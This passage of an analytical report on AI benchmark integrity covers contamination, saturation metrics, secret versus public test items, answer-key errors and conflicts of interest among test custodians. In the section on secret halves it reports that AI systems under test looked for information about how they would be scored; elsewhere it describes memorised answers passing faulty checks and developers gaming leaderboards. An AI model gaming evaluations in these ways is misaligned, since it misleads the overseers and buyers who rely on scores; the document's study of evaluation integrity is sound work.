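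The reading results were less consistent. Pupils who took both commercial tests had the same median grade equivalent on each, although the median school had fallen by about four months on Test C since 1986.

The ranking of schools was also affected. In maths, one school scored more than three years lower on Test C than on Test B, and five of the 36 were at least a year lower. Another five did slightly better on Test C. Part of this spread may come from Test B's scale, which stretches out high scores.

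A critical article, *Source of Lake Wobegon*, objects that the study doesn't identify the district or the tests, which makes the result hard to recheck. Koretz and colleagues had promised confidentiality because districts feared political trouble, and one district withdrew anyway. Their conclusion has some wider support. An earlier study by Linn and others compared state and district results with the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a national test with low stakes for schools, and concluded that some of the gains reported in the late 1980s weren't real.

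### How to settle the question for one test

A custodian could settle most of this for its own test by setting aside a random half of the items at the start. After using the other half for a year or two, it would run all the leading systems once on the hidden half. Because the halves differ only by chance, consistently lower scores on the hidden half would show that reuse or contamination had inflated scores on the other.

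The custodian would also need a test of the same skill in a different format, such as open questions instead of multiple choice. This could show whether some systems had learned only the multiple-choice format.

| Hidden half | Differently designed test | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Same scores | Same order | The level holds for this kind of question, and the ranking holds more widely |
| All systems drop equally | Same order | The level is too high, but the ranking is sound |
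| Some systems drop much more than others | Any result | The level is wrong and the ranking is unreliable |
| Same scores | Different order | The ranking may depend on practice with the format |

In the last case, the custodian could give every system the same preparation and compare the rankings again. If the rankings then agreed, unequal practice probably caused the earlier disagreement. If they still disagreed, the two tests probably measure different skills.

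The halves have to be large to detect small amounts of inflation. For a system that answers 70% of items correctly, the difference between its scores on the two halves has a standard error of 2.9 points with 500 items in each half and 0.9 points with 5,000. With 500 items per half, the comparison could reveal inflation as large as the worst in GSM1k, but it would often miss the one-point excess seen on Kaggle.

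A developer choosing between versions can rely on the ranking if close competitors keep the same order on both the hidden half and the differently designed test. A custodian that certifies systems against a pass mark also needs scores on the hidden half to match those on the other half, because a system can keep its rank and still fall below the mark.

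## Do secret tests stay valid longer?

Custodians hide test items partly because they expect a hidden test to last longer. Two findings from 2026 give mixed support for this. In a study of 60 benchmarks, hidden ones stopped separating the leading models about as often as public ones did. Then Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, moved about 60% of its index to private items or answers. The best closed model's lead over the best open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) grew from 3 points to 12, which suggests that public tests may have overstated the open models' abilities.

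### Progress and exposure

Suppose the best models score 60% on the insurance company's 500 hidden items one year and 97% two years later. If the models have really improved, the test is saturated but its scores are still accurate. The company can tell a buyer that a model answers about 97% of such questions correctly, but it can no longer say which of the top five models is best.

If the models reached 97% because the items had leaked into their training data, the company can't tell the buyer anything useful. Keeping the items secret could have prevented the leak, but it couldn't have stopped the models from getting better at insurance. A saturated test needs harder items, while a leaked test needs new items, which can be as easy as the old ones.

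### The study of 60 benchmarks

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 text-only benchmarks for language models, of which 56 were public and four were private. They started with benchmarks that major developers had used in at least five reports on their models, then added widely cited ones and others that filled gaps, such as tests in several languages.

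They call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score anyone can reach in practice. To measure this, they compare the best score, s₁, with the fifth-best, s₅, on a test of n items:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅))/√n)

S = exp(−R²)

R is the gap between the two models' scores divided by an estimate of the gap's random error. S is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the error, and close to 0 when it is large. On MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, the best model scored 99.2% and the fifth-best 98.2%, so R is 0.30 and S is 0.92. Akhtar and colleagues class an S of 0.7 or more as high saturation, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached it.

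That count depends heavily on one choice in the formula. An ordinary standard error divides by n, but this one divides by √n so that a few very large tests don't dominate the results. It treats the 500 items of MATH-500 as if there were only 22. With the ordinary formula, S for MATH-500 would be 0.14, low on the same scale. When Akhtar and colleagues applied the ordinary formula to all the benchmarks, only 18% stayed in the same band out of five, although their order from most to least saturated remained similar.

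They found no statistically meaningful difference in S between public and private tests, and rejected the hypothesis that public tests saturate faster. The two groups were similar in age, so age doesn't explain the result. A regression that also controlled for test size, format and other features found no reliable effect of secrecy either. The researchers advise custodians not to rely on hidden items alone as a long-term defence against saturation.

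However, four private tests are too few to support much of a conclusion. Suppose half of all public tests are saturated. If private tests had the same 50% chance, all four would escape saturation one time in 16, so even that result would not have been statistically significant by the usual standard. If secrecy really cut the rate to 25%, two or more of the four would still be saturated about a quarter of the time, and secrecy would appear not to help. Comparing values of S gives a little more information than counting saturated tests, but the result is still compatible with secrecy having no effect or a large one.

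S also can't show whether a test is still valid. The formula has no separate measure of the highest possible score, so it gives high values both to tests that are too hard and to tests that are nearly solved. On a private test of 100 items where the top five models scored between 2% and 5%, S would be 0.87. Akhtar and colleagues use the term "stagnation" for cases where the top models are stuck well below the highest possible score, and acknowledge that stagnation is often hard to tell from saturation. One of their examples is LiveBench, whose custodians update it regularly to limit contamination. Its S was 0.99, with the leading models scoring about 79%.

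Exposure can make a test look less saturated. If five models all score 70% on 1,000 items, S is 1. If one then memorises enough answers to score 78%, S falls to 0.59, and the test seems better at telling the top models apart. If all five memorise the answers, S rises again. A public and a private test could therefore have the same S even if only one gave accurate scores.

In the study, age and size were the two features most consistently related to saturation. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, although this trend was not significant by itself. Developers have had longer to tune their models to an old test, but models have also had longer to improve, and the study can't separate these causes. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the saturation formula includes the number of items, but more items do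 make it easier to tell closely matched models apart.

### How Artificial Analysis changed its index

Artificial Analysis combines several tests into one score, its Intelligence Index. When it announced version 4.2 in September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) said that held-out tests now made up 40% of the index, twice the share in version 4.1. It explained that private tests make it harder for AI companies to game the results. It also removed GPQA Diamond, a public science test, because models had saturated it.

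Version 5 followed in late October. The company's description of its methods lists the tests and their weights, and the weights of the private tests add up to 60%.

| Test | What models do | Weight | Items or answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Office projects with thousands of files | 15% | Private |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 15% | Private |
| AA-Omniscience | Factual questions | 15% | Private |
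| CritPt v2, hard subset | Physics research problems | 10% | Private |
| AutomationBench-AA | Tasks across business apps | 5% | Private |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific computing tasks | 15% | Public |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Software and computing tasks | 10% | Public |
| HLE-Diamond | Expert-level questions | 10% | Public |
| GDP.pdf | Questions about long documents | 5% | Public |

The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports, citing Artificial Analysis, that the gap between the best closed and best open-weight models grew from 3 points in version 4.3 to 12 in version 5. The site concludes that the private questions removed the part of the scores that came from tuning to public ones.

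If that were the main cause, the widest gaps should be on the private tests, but the two that IT之家 calls the most glaring are on public ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open-weight leader, scored 37% on HLE-Diamond, and Claude Opus 5.5, which leads the whole index, scored 68%. HLE-Diamond has a weight of 10%, so it accounts for 3.1 of the 12 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 34% on Terminal-Bench-Science, and GPT-6 Astra scored 63%. Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked first among all models on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which is also public. The open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28% on FrontierCode 2.0, which is private, ahead of Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon at 25.7%.

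Artificial Analysis also changed what the index measures, giving much more weight to tasks that require a model to use software tools over many steps. FrontierCode 2.0 tests whether a change to a program is good enough for its maintainers to accept, and a model scores zero if it fails any essential check. Replacing tests can by itself change scores a lot. In January 2026, The Decoder reported that the top score fell from 73 to 50 when Artificial Analysis introduced version 4.0 with three new tests.

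The size of the gap also depends on the scale. AA-Briefcase produces a chess-style rating, which Artificial Analysis converts to a score by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. A lead of 200 rating points becomes 10 percentage points on that test and 1.5 points on the index. If the company had divided by 1,000 instead, the same lead would become 3 points on the index.

IT之家's figures also provide an accidental check on the exposure explanation, because they include some models at several effort settings, which control how much a model reasons before it answers. In version 5, the gap between the settings of Claude Sonnet 5.5 grew from 20 points to 29, and for GPT-6.1 Sol it doubled to 20. All of a model's settings use the same trained model, so they have had the same exposure to test items. The new tests therefore seem to spread scores out more even when exposure is the same. But a model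 may need little effort to recall a memorised answer, so removing leaked questions could also widen the gap between settings.

Earlier versions of the index don't show the gap growing with the private share. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put the gap at 6 points in April, before the company doubled the private share to 40%. It was 3 points by version 4.3, to which the company had added another private test. New models came out in the meantime, so this isn't a clean comparison either. The gap depends even more on which open model is used. Moonshot had not yet released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro when version 5 appeared, and the best models with released weights scored 32, 26 points behind the leader.

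Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into its own index. On that index, the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026. Some open models may well have inflated scores on public tests, as some did on GSM8K. Artificial Analysis would need to score the same models on public and private items of the same kind to find out how much any inflation contributed to the 12 points.

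### Errors in hidden and public tests

Hiding the test items excludes people who might notice mistakes in them. Mistakes are common. Akhtar and colleagues found documented problems with 40 of the 60 benchmarks they studied, including wrong answers, ambiguous questions and contamination.

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult maths problems that Epoch AI keeps almost entirely private. In June 2026, Epoch published a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Researchers first described the benchmark in November 2024, so some of these errors may have affected published scores for 19 months. A mathematician who doubted a result couldn't read the problem to check the answer unless they had helped write or review the test, or worked for OpenAI, which funded the benchmark and has access to many of its problems.

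If every error had caused the test to reject the right answer, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 58%. But some errors may not have affected the scoring, so the 42% doesn't measure how far off the old scores were. A wrong answer key also doesn't lower the score of a model that would have failed the problem anyway, so wrong keys lower scores more as models improve.

SWE-bench Verified, the public test of software engineering, had a similar problem. In each of its 500 items, a model must fix a fault in a real program, and automatic checks test whether the fix works. OpenAI's audit, *Why we no longer evaluate on SWE-bench Verified*, published in February 2026, focused on 138 items that models often failed. It found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty checks that could reject a correct solution. Some checks required one particular way of writing the fix, and others tested for things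 that weren't part of the task.

That is about 82 faulty items, or 16% of the whole test. A model that solved all 500 problems correctly could fail those 82 and score 84%. The true number may be higher because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 items. The 59.4% can't be compared directly with FrontierMath's 42%, since OpenAI chose to audit the items most likely to be faulty.

Faulty checks also increased the advantage a model could get from contamination. OpenAI found that the training data of leading models included some of the problems. A model that had memorized the original programmer's fix could reproduce it and pass a check that rejected every other correct solution. A score well above 84% would therefore have been a reason to suspect contamination rather than unusual skill.

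SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath give no evidence that publishing a test's items makes people find errors sooner. OpenAI published the items of SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, after software developers had screened them for unfair checks. Its audit of the test came 18 months later, almost the same delay as for FrontierMath. In both cases, an organisation that had helped create the test published the correction.

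Making the test public did help once someone looked for errors, because anyone can read the 82 disputed checks and decide whether OpenAI was right. That matters because OpenAI sells coding models and had an interest in their scores. OpenAI also needed nobody's permission for this audit or for its 2026 audit of SWE-bench Pro, another coding test with public problems. A developer that suspected errors in FrontierMath would have had to persuade Epoch to look for them.

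Outsiders can help improve a test when its questions are public. The organisations behind Humanity's Last Exam produced HLE-Diamond by cleaning and refining the original public questions with input from researchers. When Artificial Analysis corrected errors and ambiguities in its private AA-Omniscience test, most outsiders had never seen the questions. Its corrections may be just as good, but nobody else can easily check them.

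A custodian can check for errors without publishing the items by paying reviewers who had no part in writing the test to solve a random sample without seeing the answer key. If they checked 100 items from a test in which 42% had errors they could detect, they would find about 42 faulty items, and almost certainly more than 30. Such a review would have revealed a problem on the scale of FrontierMath's before the first model took the test.

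The custodian can also use the measure of discrimination described earlier to look for items that the best models fail and weaker ones pass. It can do this in private, or give outside statisticians a table of results that identifies the items only by number. The statisticians could then tell the custodian that item 217 looks wrong without seeing the question. But developers shouldn't receive that table while the test is in use.

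### An experiment that would settle the question

To measure how secrecy affects a test's validity over time, a custodian would need public and secret items that otherwise differ only by chance. The check in the previous section splits an existing test once. For this measurement, the custodian would randomly split a new test before anyone had seen it, publish one half, and test several generations of models on both halves.

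1. The custodian has 4,000 items written to one specification and checked by the same reviewers, then assigns them at random to two halves.
2. It runs current models on both halves, to measure any difference in difficulty that arose by chance.
3. It publishes one half with the answer key and keeps the other secret.
4. Each time developers release a new generation of models, it runs them on both halves under the same conditions. It doesn't reveal scores on the secret half until the experiment ends, so developers can't use them for selection.
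5. For each generation, it subtracts the secret score from the public score, then subtracts the difference it found in step 2. What remains is the inflation caused by publishing the items.

The results might look like this invented example, which gives the average score of the five best models.

| Generation | Public half | Secret half | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before publication | 51% | 50% | |
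| First | 67% | 63% | 3 points |
| Second | 86% | 77% | 8 points |
| Third | 97% | 89% | 7 points |

In this example, real progress raised the secret score by 39 points, and publication added as many as 8 more to the public score. This inflation shrinks in the last row only because the public score can't go much higher. By the third generation the public half is close to saturation while the secret half still has some room, so secrecy would have extended the test's useful life by perhaps one generation. If both halves had reached 97% at the same time, secrecy would not have extended it.

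If each half has 2,000 items and a model is about 70% accurate, the difference between its scores on the two halves has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The measurement in step 2 should reduce this error, because an item that is hard for one generation is often hard for the next. The custodian could therefore detect inflation of 3 or 4 points in most cases. It should report results for each developer separately, since a small average gain could hide a large gain by one company.

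The secret half has to stay secret throughout. The custodian would ideally run it in secure enclaves rather than through developers' APIs. In several incidents in 2026, AI systems under test looked for information about how they would be scored, so the custodian also has to keep the items and answer keys out of the systems' reach.

The experiment would measure only the effect of publishing particular items. To detect gains from practicing that type of question, the custodian would also need the differently designed test described in the previous section.

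Some custodians already have part of the data. The first version of AA-Omniscience had 6,000 questions, and Artificial Analysis published 600 of them. If it chose those at random, it could compare later models' scores on the 600 with their scores on the 5,400 it kept back. For a model that answers half the questions correctly, the difference would have a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. MLCommons could make a similar comparison between AILuminate's practice and hidden prompts.

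A full experiment could also measure whether secrecy leaves more errors in a test. The two halves should start with about the same number of errors, because the same people wrote and checked them. Anyone could report mistakes in the public half, while the custodian would look for mistakes in the secret half with its usual staff and methods. At the end, a new panel would review every item in both halves. If the public had found 60 of 100 errors in one half and the custodian only 20 of 100 in the other, secrecy would have left 40 more errors uncorrected. The custodian could then rescore every model with the corrected answer keys and see whether those errors had distorted the results more than publication had.

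## Can the holder of a test be independent of those it tests?

A custodian that keeps half its test items secret also decides what to tell everyone else about the results. Readers have more reason to doubt what it reports if it earns money from the companies it tests. Esposito and Zhang (2026) say in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that most organisations behind the leading AI tests have employment, funding or access ties to the developers they evaluate.

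### FrontierMath and OpenAI

When OpenAI presented its o3 model in December 2024, it said the model had solved just over 25% of FrontierMath. Other leading models had solved less than 2%, according to *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025). On the same day, Epoch AI updated its paper on the benchmark to thank OpenAI for its support. The public did not learn until January that OpenAI also had most of the problems and solutions.

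A contractor made the complaint in a forum post called *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. The mathematicians who wrote the problems had signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch had told them not to discuss the problems by email or put them in shared online editors. These precautions protected the problems from outsiders, but many of the mathematicians didn't know that an AI developer already had a copy.

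Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised in a reply to the post. He said the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing who was paying and what OpenAI could see. Epoch had told some contributors that an AI company was involved, but hadn't named it. He added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later gave a somewhat different account. Epoch needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement publicly, but the agreement had not stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor.

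According to the same statement, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It receives the questions for all of them and the solutions for all but 50. Epoch can test any company's model and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the questions and answers to anyone else.

Several people who replied to the contractor's post pointed out that, even with a promise not to train on the problems, OpenAI could test many small experimental models on them and keep the methods that worked best. Nat McAleese of OpenAI denied that the company had done this as well, saying that it had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI's report was accurate. But The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes him as saying that Epoch couldn't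 vouch for the score until it had tested the model on the held-out problems, which it was still preparing.

In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer thought the 50 problems would not settle the matter, because OpenAI would own and receive even these questions. He wanted to see how o3 did on problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen. Most FrontierMath problems take a specialist several hours and the hardest take days, so a large company could easily pay to have 50 solved.

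Epoch arranged a stronger holdout for Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI had 28 of the original 48 problems, while Epoch kept the questions and solutions to the other 20. In two runs, GPT-5 Pro solved five of the 20 held-out problems (25%) and three of the 28 that OpenAI had (11%) at least once. If OpenAI's access had raised the score much, the model should have done better on the problems OpenAI had. But the standard error of the difference is about 11 points, so a small advantage could have gone unnoticed. The result also can't show how OpenAI used the earlier problems when it built o3.

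By November 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* disclosed beside the scores that OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. Other developers can't use that part to compare their own experimental models. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page on a newer collection of unsolved problems sets different terms. It offers paid access to the programs that check solutions, and promises to grant that access uniformly and give nobody exclusive rights.

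### Scale AI's two businesses

Scale AI, which wrote the GSM1k maths problems, sells training data to AI developers and also ranks their models on its SEAL leaderboards. In *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, Bansal and Maini (2025) found that its customers and the companies it ranked both included OpenAI and Cohere. They worry that a company in this position has a reason to design tests that suit its customers. A customer might also buy more data in the hope of a better rank.

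Scale argues that SEAL's private prompts and expert judges give cleaner results than public tests. Bansal and Maini accept that private prompts make contamination and gaming harder, and they say they don't see bias in SEAL's current rankings. But they worry that bias could arise even if everyone at a company like Scale were honest, because the same experts might write training answers for one model and later judge it against others.

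They simulated this with two AI models in place of the experts.

1. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had nearly equal ratings at the time, each answered the same 10,000 instructions.
2. The researchers trained one copy of a Mistral model on GPT-4o's answers and another copy on Claude's.
3. Both copies answered 805 new questions.
4. GPT-4o and Claude each judged which copy had given the better answer.

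| Judge | Preferred the copy trained on GPT-4o's answers | Preferred the copy trained on Claude's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 39.1% | 60.9% |

Each judge rated the copy trained on its own answers more favorably than the other judge did. On the chess-style scale that many leaderboards use, the copy trained on GPT-4o's answers was 7 points ahead of the other copy according to GPT-4o and 81 points behind according to Claude. The gap between the judges, nearly 12 percentage points, is too large to be due to chance.

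The experiment can't show which judge was more biased, because it had no neutral judge. Bansal and Maini calculate a self-bias of 12.9% for GPT-4o and 10.5% for Claude, but both figures come from the same difference of 93 verdicts, divided by different totals. The figures are therefore no evidence for their suggestion that the two models may judge in different ways. Language models tend to recognise and prefer their own writing, and human experts may do so less.

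The risk of bias is greatest when judges compare answers by taste. Each answer on GSM1k is a number, so a marker's preferences hardly matter. Scale could still have chosen problems that suited its customers, so its checks of the problems against GSM8K were important.

### Chatbot Arena and Llama 4

Chatbot Arena rates models from visitors' votes, without fixed items or paid judges. Each visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Bansal and Maini note that a voter can defeat the anonymity by asking each model its name. They also say that some developers, including the makers of Google's Gemma models, have trained on conversations released from the site to raise their ratings.

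In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) accused Chatbot Arena of favouring large companies. Some developers could test many versions of a model privately and reveal only the one they chose. The researchers counted 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received about 30%. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the site.

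If 27 versions are equally good and each rating has a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high. The site's operators replied that any developer was free to submit more models, and that they published a score only for the version a developer released. This answers part of the complaint, because picking the highest-rated version doesn't inflate the published rating if that rating is based on new votes cast after the release. The developer still gains from learning what voters like, and gains more if it can run more trials than its rivals.

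Meta advertised Llama 4 with the rating of an experimental version tuned for conversation, then released a different version to the public. Meta denied training on test sets. The operators said Meta had not followed their policy as they intended, and they tightened it. Yann LeCun, who had been Meta's chief AI scientist, later said in an interview that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) reports that he explained that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

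The score misled readers because it belonged to a model that nobody could download. Hidden test items would not have prevented this, since the voters wrote their questions on the spot and Meta couldn't have memorised them.

### Artificial Analysis changes its index

Artificial Analysis revised its Intelligence Index in September 2026, just after OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. It gave ordinary reasons for the revision, which were to make gaming harder and to drop a saturated public test. But by then it could have known which models a change would favour, though the timing doesn't show that it wanted to help or hurt anyone.

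A small change in how tests are weighted can reverse a ranking. Suppose model X scores 70 on coding and 50 on science, and model Y scores 55 and 63. If the two tests count equally, X leads by 60 to 59. If the custodian raises the weight of science to 60%, Y leads by 59.8 to 58. The custodian can make this change while keeping every test score accurate and all the questions secret.

Esposito and Zhang describe this kind of influence with a formula for the weight of an item:

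ω = ω₀ + λ × ℓ × a

Here ω₀ is the weight the item would have without pressure, ℓ is the effort a developer puts into lobbying, and a is positive if the item suits that developer's models. λ is how easily the custodian gives way, so lobbying has no effect if λ is zero. The paper adds that a custodian rarely needs to alter the weights, because it can shape the result by choosing which skills to test and when to retire an item.

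A custodian can answer suspicions about a revision by scoring the same models under the old and new versions and publishing both rankings. If the order changes, readers can see which test caused the change and decide whether the reason for adding that test was good.

### Four ways to influence a result

These cases involve different kinds of influence, and secrecy prevents only the first.

| Source of influence | Example | What secrecy does |
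|---|---|---|
| Seeing the items | OpenAI had most FrontierMath problems and solutions | Prevents it, if the secrecy covers the funder too |
| Paying the custodian | OpenAI funded FrontierMath, and Scale ranks its customers | Nothing, and it can hide favouritism in the choice of items |
| Choosing which results appear | Developers tested private versions on Chatbot Arena | Nothing, and hidden attempts make it worse |
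| Changing the scoring | Artificial Analysis revised its index after a major launch | Nothing, because weights can favour a model without exposing any items |

A company may have only one of these. For example, a funder may help choose which subjects the test covers without ever seeing an item, and a developer can submit 27 versions of its model without paying anything.

### Disclosure and separation

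Disclosing funding and access is the easiest remedy. It lets readers ask for better evidence, as they did once they knew about OpenAI's role in FrontierMath, though it doesn't change anyone's incentives. Disclosure has to come before the results, and it should also reach the people who write the test questions, since some of them might refuse to help a developer. One person who replied to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* objected only that Epoch had concealed the funding and access.

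The agreement should also be in writing. A mathematician who had contributed problems doubted that this would help much, because outsiders couldn't check whether OpenAI kept its word. Another reader answered that a company takes a bigger legal risk if it breaks a written promise and a whistleblower reveals it. A useful agreement would forbid using the items for selection, which a promise not to train on them would still allow.

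Bansal and Maini suggest that companies like Scale follow the example of finance, where firms must put barriers between divisions whose interests conflict. A data company could use different staff, prompts and judges for its two businesses. This would reduce the bias in Bansal and Maini's simulation, but the company's owners would still profit from keeping customers happy. Selling one of the businesses would remove that motive.

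Separation is expensive if few people can write difficult items, because a custodian that refused to hire anyone who had written training data would have to choose from an even smaller group. Esposito and Zhang studied more than 1,000 professionals who do AI training and evaluation work through micro1, a recruitment platform. The premium over their usual hourly pay was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest. Micro1 sells this kind of labour, so it benefits if people believe experts are scarce.

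*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, recommends that governments and charities fund permanent testing outside the leading AI companies. It names Epoch and RAND itself among the organisations that already do some of this work. FrontierMath shows that being outside those companies isn't enough to make a tester independent. Epoch was a separate organisation with a good reputation, but it had accepted a contract that gave a developer ownership of the test items.

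It had approached several possible funders before it reached that agreement. Esposito and Zhang argue that such difficulties arise because a good test benefits many people who never pay for it. If a test is worth $10 million in total to the people who rely on it but can earn its maker only $2 million, the maker has no commercial reason to spend more than $2 million. A ban on developers' money would therefore prevent some tests from being written unless someone else paid. Developers could instead pay a fixed fee into a common fund, with no say in how the custodian spends it and no refund after a bad result.

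### Publishing every result and fixing the rules

A custodian can stop developers from hiding attempts by publishing every result, as NIST does for face recognition. On Chatbot Arena, this would have meant listing all 27 versions Meta tested privately when it released one. Developers may object that this reveals their plans, so the custodian could wait until the release, or publish only the number of attempts and the spread of scores, which is enough to estimate the selection bias.

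The custodian can announce rules for changing the scoring before it knows who will benefit. It might promise to replace any test on which the top five models all score above 95%, to revise the index only on two fixed dates a year, and to keep the old version running for six months after each change. It would need to allow exceptions for serious errors and explain each one publicly.

Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan (2026), in *IB²*, describe a test of office work that uses several such rules. The researchers work at Iterate.ai, an enterprise AI company. They publish the procedure but keep the test's 128 tasks secret, and they record a hash of the plan for each run before releasing any tasks. When a system fails to return a usable response, whoever decides how to handle the failure can't see whether the answers were correct. Leaving failed responses out of the calculation changed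 the ranking of the systems they tested, so someone who chose the rule after seeing the results could sometimes choose which system came first.

Even here, some of the rules were set after testing began. Two hosting companies ran the same model and scored 26.12 and 62.25. Stenstrom and colleagues later found that each company's service had a limit that kept it from meeting the test's full requirements, and they completed their check for such limits only after both runs. They disclose this, so readers can treat those two results differently from later ones. A third company passed the full check before its run, but the researchers withhold its name because its terms of service prohibit benchmarking, so a company can keep its name off a result without having any influence over the tester.

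None of these rules would reveal a biased choice of questions. An outside auditor could look for bias by examining a random sample of the secret items, the access records and the list of rejected items, and could then publish a report that doesn't quote any questions. Neither the custodian nor a funder should be able to replace the auditor after a bad report. Under the terms Epoch published, an audit of FrontierMath's commissioned problems would need OpenAI's written permission, so the company with the most obvious interest in the result could refuse it.

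Secure enclaves can help an auditor confirm which software ran, but they can't show who paid for the test items or why the custodian chose them.

### Who decides what counts as progress?

Even a custodian with no financial ties would decide which skills to measure, and developers, investors and journalists would pay more attention to those skills than to others. Esposito and Zhang call this epistemic power, meaning power over what people believe about AI progress. They think it has material effects because investors and regulators act on the scores.

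Branford and Kraft draw on the philosopher Iris Marion Young to argue that benchmarks can cause injustice even when nobody intends it. Large companies can afford to compete for the top scores, which bring them trust, citations and customers, and smaller research groups have to follow the same agenda to be noticed. Test writers also build their own outlook into the tests. In an earlier study of 20 question-answering benchmarks, Kraft and two colleagues found that several had too many questions about men and Western places, and that most of the popular ones came from elite Western institutions.

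This is a good reason to have several custodians with different backgrounds and to let users of AI systems help choose what the tests cover, but a weaker reason to dismiss existing results. Branford and Kraft say the deal between OpenAI and Epoch invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation. But GPT-5 Pro did at least as well on the Tier 4 problems OpenAI hadn't seen as on those it had, and anyone who doubts an OpenAI score can ask for the held-out result.

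Like Truong and colleagues, Esposito and Zhang would keep current items secret. They would publish how the custodian is run, who writes the items, and when the custodian retires them. In their mathematical model, publishing items makes a test less valid and publishing procedures makes it more valid. The model assumes both effects, so it clarifies their position but is not evidence for it.

### Evidence that a custodian is independent enough

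A developer can use a test from a custodian with conflicts of interest if the test still helps it choose between versions of its own system. Buyers and regulators who rely on a certificate need more, mostly evidence they can check.

They should first be able to read the contracts, which should show that no tested company owns the items, can veto a publication or an audit, or provides so much of the custodian's income that the custodian would have to close without it. The contracts should also show who has had access to the items since they were written. If a funder has seen some items, the custodian should report the scores of that funder's models on seen and unseen items separately. Both sets of items would have to be much larger than in Tier 4 to reveal a small advantage.

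When a test relies on judgement, a second group of judges with no ties to the custodian or its customers could re-mark a random sample of answers without knowing which model wrote them. If customers' models score several points lower with the second group and other companies' models don't, the original judges probably favoured the customers. About 800 comparisons, the number Bansal and Maini used, would be enough to reveal a bias as large as the one they simulated.

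The custodian's record is also evidence of its independence. A complete list of submissions, including withdrawn ones, would show whether it has published bad results for the companies that pay it. Dated copies of its rules would show whether it changed them before or after it saw the scores. A new custodian has no such record, so a regulator could have a second organisation repeat some of its tests with separate items. The regulator would accept the custodian's certificates alone only after the two organisations' results had agreed for several rounds.
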